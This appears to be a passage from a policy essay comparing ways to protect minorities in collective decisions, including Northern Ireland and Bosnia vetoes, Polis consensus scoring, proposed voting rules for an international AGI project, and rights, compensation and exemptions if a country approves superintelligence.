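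The disadvantage to people outside the two blocs has grown. Slugger O'Toole's *Has Northern Ireland’s community veto problem been solved?* (2026) reports on a seminar this month where Schwartz presented estimates of how often each party's votes would decide the result if every combination of parties were equally likely. The Alliance Party, now the third largest, belongs to neither bloc. Its chance of deciding the result falls by about 41 percentage points when the Assembly switches from simple majorities to cross-community voting, and only the DUP's chance rises.

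Schwartz proposed presuming that petitions about flags, language and national identity are legitimate unless the measure they oppose can be shown to do no appreciable harm to the objecting community. He doubted that a petition of 24 November against a bill on staffing Irish-language schools would pass this test. He thought some supervision by judges of how the test was applied was probably inevitable.

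### Bosnia's vital-interest veto

Bosnia already uses judges in this way. The peace agreement that ended its war in 1995 created a House of Peoples with 15 delegates, five each for the Bosniaks, Croats and Serbs. Three of a people's five delegates can declare that a proposal would destroy its "vital national interest". According to Bosnia's Parliamentary Assembly, the proposal then needs a majority of the delegates present from each people. If most delegates of another people object to the claim, a commission with one member from each people has five days to settle the matter. If it fails, the case goes to the Constitutional Court.

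A group can therefore invoke the veto and still lose. Republika Srpska, the mainly Serb half of Bosnia and Herzegovina, has a similar procedure, and in October 2025 its constitutional court rejected a Bosniak claim about a law on referendums (N1, *RS Constitutional Court rules no violation of Bosniak vital national interest*, 2025). Another Bosniak challenge went to the same court after talks failed in July 2026 (Grujić, *Bosniak Caucus veto referred to RS CC*, 2026). Court review makes it harder to use the veto as leverage in bargaining, but a minority has to trust the judges.

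Bosnia has another veto that requires neither a claim about vital interests nor court review. Ten of the 42 members of the lower house can block a law if they make up two-thirds of the members from Republika Srpska. *Of veto players and entity-voting* (Bahtić-Kunrath, 2018) studied the laws that parliament adopted and rejected between 2006 and 2010, and concluded that this kind of voting is an important reason why reform stalls. A party that can use this veto has little reason to use the vital-interests veto, which it must justify.

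Bosnians who do not identify as Bosniak, Croat or Serb, including Jews and Roma, are called "Others" in the constitution and cannot sit in the House of Peoples. The European Court of Human Rights found in three rulings that this system violated their right to stand for office. 50 Shades of Federalism's *The Discrimination of the “Others” in Bosnia and Herzegovina* recounts that in June 2025 the court overturned a later ruling about their right to vote, because the man who brought the case did not qualify as a victim.

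Other countries give groups powers weaker than a veto. In Belgium, three-quarters of the members of a language group in parliament can suspend a bill and send it to a cabinet with equal numbers of French and Dutch speakers. In South Tyrol, the mainly German-speaking province in northern Italy, a language group can challenge a bill in court if it lacked the support of two-thirds of the group's members. These procedures delay bills or force the majority to give reasons, but they cannot block everything indefinitely.

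### How Polis measures agreement

Polis is an online platform for large public discussions. Taiwan used it when deciding how to regulate ride-sharing. People submit short statements and vote on each other's. The software then groups participants who voted similarly and looks for statements that every group tends to support.

The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* explains the measure, which is meant to counter the tyranny of the majority. For each group, Polis estimates the chance that a random member agrees with a statement, then multiplies the estimates together. In the example, 90 percent of group A and 20 percent of group B approve, so the score is 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. The platform adds 1 to the number of people who agree and 2 to the number of votes, so that a group with hardly any votes starts near one half instead of at zero or one:

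(72 + 1)/(80 + 2) × (4 + 1)/(20 + 2) = 73/82 × 5/22 ≈ 0.20.

If the same 76 approvals were spread evenly across both groups, the unsmoothed score would be 0.76 × 0.76, or about 0.58. A small group united against a statement can therefore keep the statement's score low, however popular it is with everyone else.

The scores are useful for ranking statements within one discussion but work poorly as a pass mark. A proposal with 70 percent support in each of five groups would score 0.7⁵, or about 0.17, which is lower than the 0.18 in the example. Taiwan turned the idea into a threshold by asking for approval from all of the larger group and half of the smaller one, according to a transcript in the Taiwanese archive SayIt. Under that rule, the project would need 90 approvals out of 100.

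Multiplying the groups' approval rates can also give odd results. Blair, de Raaij and colleagues (2026), in *The Structure of Bridging*, consider groups of 70 and 30 people and a statement that 60 of the 100 approve. If 60 percent of each group approves, the statement scores 0.36. If all 30 people in the smaller group approve but only 30 of the 70 in the larger group do, it scores about 0.43, even though most of the larger group does not approve. Remesh, a similar platform that the UN used in Libya, instead uses the lowest approval rate in any group, so the statement scores higher when approval is equal across the groups.

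They mainly criticize both platforms for dividing people in only one way. They would instead split the participants repeatedly, each time by how they voted on a different statement, and average the results. The same person could then belong to a minority on religion and a majority on taxes.

### Proposals for AI

Several recent proposals apply rules like these to AI, though mostly to how it should behave or which governments should control it. The most detailed is Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a tentative plan for a coalition of democracies to build AI that can do essentially all economically useful work, and later superintelligence. The nine founding members would be the United States, Canada and seven close allies in Europe, Asia and the Pacific. Votes would depend on investment, with the United States holding 52 percent and the other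 founders 15 percent between them. Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as whether to deploy a system, would need two-thirds of the votes and two-thirds of the founders.

The United States could block any major decision, because the rest of the world would have at most 48 percent of the votes. Any four founders could also block one. The non-founding countries together, home to about 90 percent of humanity, would have at most 33 percent, just too little to block a decision. Forethought admits that limiting which countries are founders is unjust to most of the world, but thinks it may be the only feasible way to stop one country from deciding everything.

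*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) explains why powerful countries would insist on terms like these. It discusses AI chips that would enforce internationally agreed rules, and who should be able to change those rules. If 67 of 100 votes were enough, any country with fewer than 34 could fear that the others would slow down the chips or models it relied on. Major states would therefore bargain for a veto. They would get it because of their power, which a small Indigenous people does not need in order to hold the right to free, prior and informed consent (FPIC).

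In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) call for collective decisions within countries at every stage of AI development, beginning with whether to build a system at all. They accept that some groups' preferences may deserve more weight at some stages. Landemore's plan for a global consultation could similarly report results by region rather than as one worldwide average.

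*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) criticises the principles that Anthropic drew up with members of the American public for reflecting majority views and leaving minority views aside. A better measure of consensus would not entirely fix this. Polis can keep out a principle that one group hates, but it will not bring in a principle that only one group needs. A rule against imitating a minority's dead or revealing its sacred stories, for example, would have to be guaranteed as a right.

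### Who draws the groups

The outcome of any rule that counts groups depends on how the groups are drawn. Suppose the 100 voters were divided by age instead, into two groups of 50 with 38 approvals in each. The project would pass under a concurrent majority, even though nobody had changed their vote.

Switzerland defines the protected groups by territory, which is stable and easy to check but doesn't help minorities scattered across the country. Bosnia's constitution names three peoples and leaves out everyone else. Members of Northern Ireland's Assembly choose their own label, and some have changed it to alter the result of a vote. In November 2001 David Trimble lost a vote to become first minister despite the support of about 70 percent of the Assembly, because he also needed a majority of unionists and only 29 of 59 backed him. He won four days later, after three Alliance members temporarily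 relabelled themselves unionists.

Software can find groups without asking people to label themselves, but the Computational Democracy Project's *Opinion Groups* acknowledges that there is no one right way to do it. Dividing people by how they vote on superintelligence itself would be pointless, because the 24 opponents would become a group with zero percent approval and every losing side would have a veto. Polis reduces the problem by using people's answers to many questions, though a determined campaign could still teach its supporters to answer alike.

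A majority also has to approve the groups at some point, so it could define them in its own favour. Bachmann and colleagues would let a deliberative council with expert advisers decide how much weight each group gets. That seems better than leaving the decision to a company, but somebody still has to choose the council.

A group also needs someone to speak for it. Unionists and Bosniaks elect representatives, and an Indigenous people has its own institutions. The translators whose jobs are at risk could perhaps rely on a union, but many would not belong to one. Children have no vote, and people not yet born also have an interest in the decision.

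A country that wanted to use a concurrent majority for superintelligence would therefore do best to start with groups that already have their own institutions, such as Indigenous nations, regions and perhaps recognised language communities. It could let them object only to effects that others would not feel, and ask a court to check that each objection met this condition. This would protect many affected minorities, but scattered opponents would still be outvoted.

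### Rights, compensation and exemptions

Minorities can also be protected by enforceable rights, which let even one person challenge a majority of any size in court without having to win or block a vote. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) argues that no survey or weighted vote can justify curtailing fundamental rights. European Union law already gives people a qualified right not to be subject to important decisions made solely by a machine. A country that allowed superintelligence could add a right to a human judge, or a right for a people to keep its own courts and schools. Waldron would object that judges also disagree about rights and settle their disagreements by majority vote. Still, a government must give reasons when it defends itself in court, as Canadian governments must when they override Aboriginal title.

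Compensation suits people whose losses money can make up for. If the 76 supporters in the example each gained 1 unit from the project and the 24 opponents each lost 2, the supporters could pay the full 48 units and still keep about a third of their gain. But the compensation has to actually be paid, and governments often promise that the winners from a new technology or trade deal will help the losers, then do little. A tax on AI companies, paid directly into a fund for displaced workers, would be more reliable than a promise to retrain them later.

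Exemptions let a minority stay out of something the majority has chosen. The United States lets many Amish people, who reject much modern technology, stay out of Social Security, and in 1972 its Supreme Court let Amish parents take their children out of school after the eighth grade. Such exemptions work because few people want them and everyone else can carry on. They fail when the benefit depends on almost everyone taking part. About 95 percent of people have to be immune to measles to prevent outbreaks, so a country can exempt only a few from vaccination.

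To protect the freedom to live without AI, somebody has to keep and pay for human clerks, paper forms and schools without AI tutors. Majorities will sometimes support such protection. In 2023 about 94 percent of voters in Geneva approved a constitutional right to digital integrity, which includes a right to a life offline. But a farmer who refuses to use AI still has to sell wheat at a price set by farms that use it. If superintelligence made human labour nearly worthless, people who wanted to live without it would need land, energy and an income as well as a legal right.

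### If the danger is extinction

Most of these protections assume that the country still exists after the decision, with courts and officials who can enforce its laws.

| Protection | If people lose jobs or a way of life | If humans lose control or die out |
|---|---|---|
| Supermajority | Helps if enough people object | Can stop the project beforehand, if enough people object |
| Concurrent majority | Helps recognised groups | Can stop the project beforehand, if one group refuses |
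| Enforceable rights | Help before and after | Help only beforehand |
| Compensation | Helps if money can replace the loss | Useless |
| Exemptions and life without AI | Help while alternatives survive | Useless |

If superintelligence caused human extinction, an Amish farmer would die with everyone else, and nobody would be left to pay or receive compensation. Loss of control might be slower than extinction, but a court order would give him little protection if no human could make the system obey it. A rich country could offer generous exemptions and compensation and still do nothing about the danger that most frightens the signatories of the *Statement on Superintelligence*.

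The voting rules apply before anyone builds the system, so they can still help, but only indirectly. In the example, a two-thirds rule would let the project go ahead whether the chance of extinction was 1 percent or 50 percent, as long as 76 people approved. A concurrent majority would stop it, but only because group B happened to oppose it. If both groups were equally badly informed, neither rule would protect anyone.

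Rights that apply before training begins are probably more useful to a dissenter than another voting threshold. Any citizen could have the right to see the safety evidence, have independent experts examine it, and ask a court to halt the project until the developer shows that the risk is below a limit set by law. This would not give the dissenter a veto, because the court could rule against her. But she would not have to show that she belonged to a particular group or faced more danger than anyone else.

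Existing courts are badly prepared for such cases. In 2008 two men sued in Hawaii to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, because they feared it could create a black hole that would destroy the Earth. Physicists had good reasons to think they were wrong. The judge ruled that the American government did not control the project enough for the court to have jurisdiction, and dismissed the case without deciding whether the collider was safe. A Uruguayan who wanted to stop an American superintelligence would need a court that could hear her complaint and that the American government would obey.
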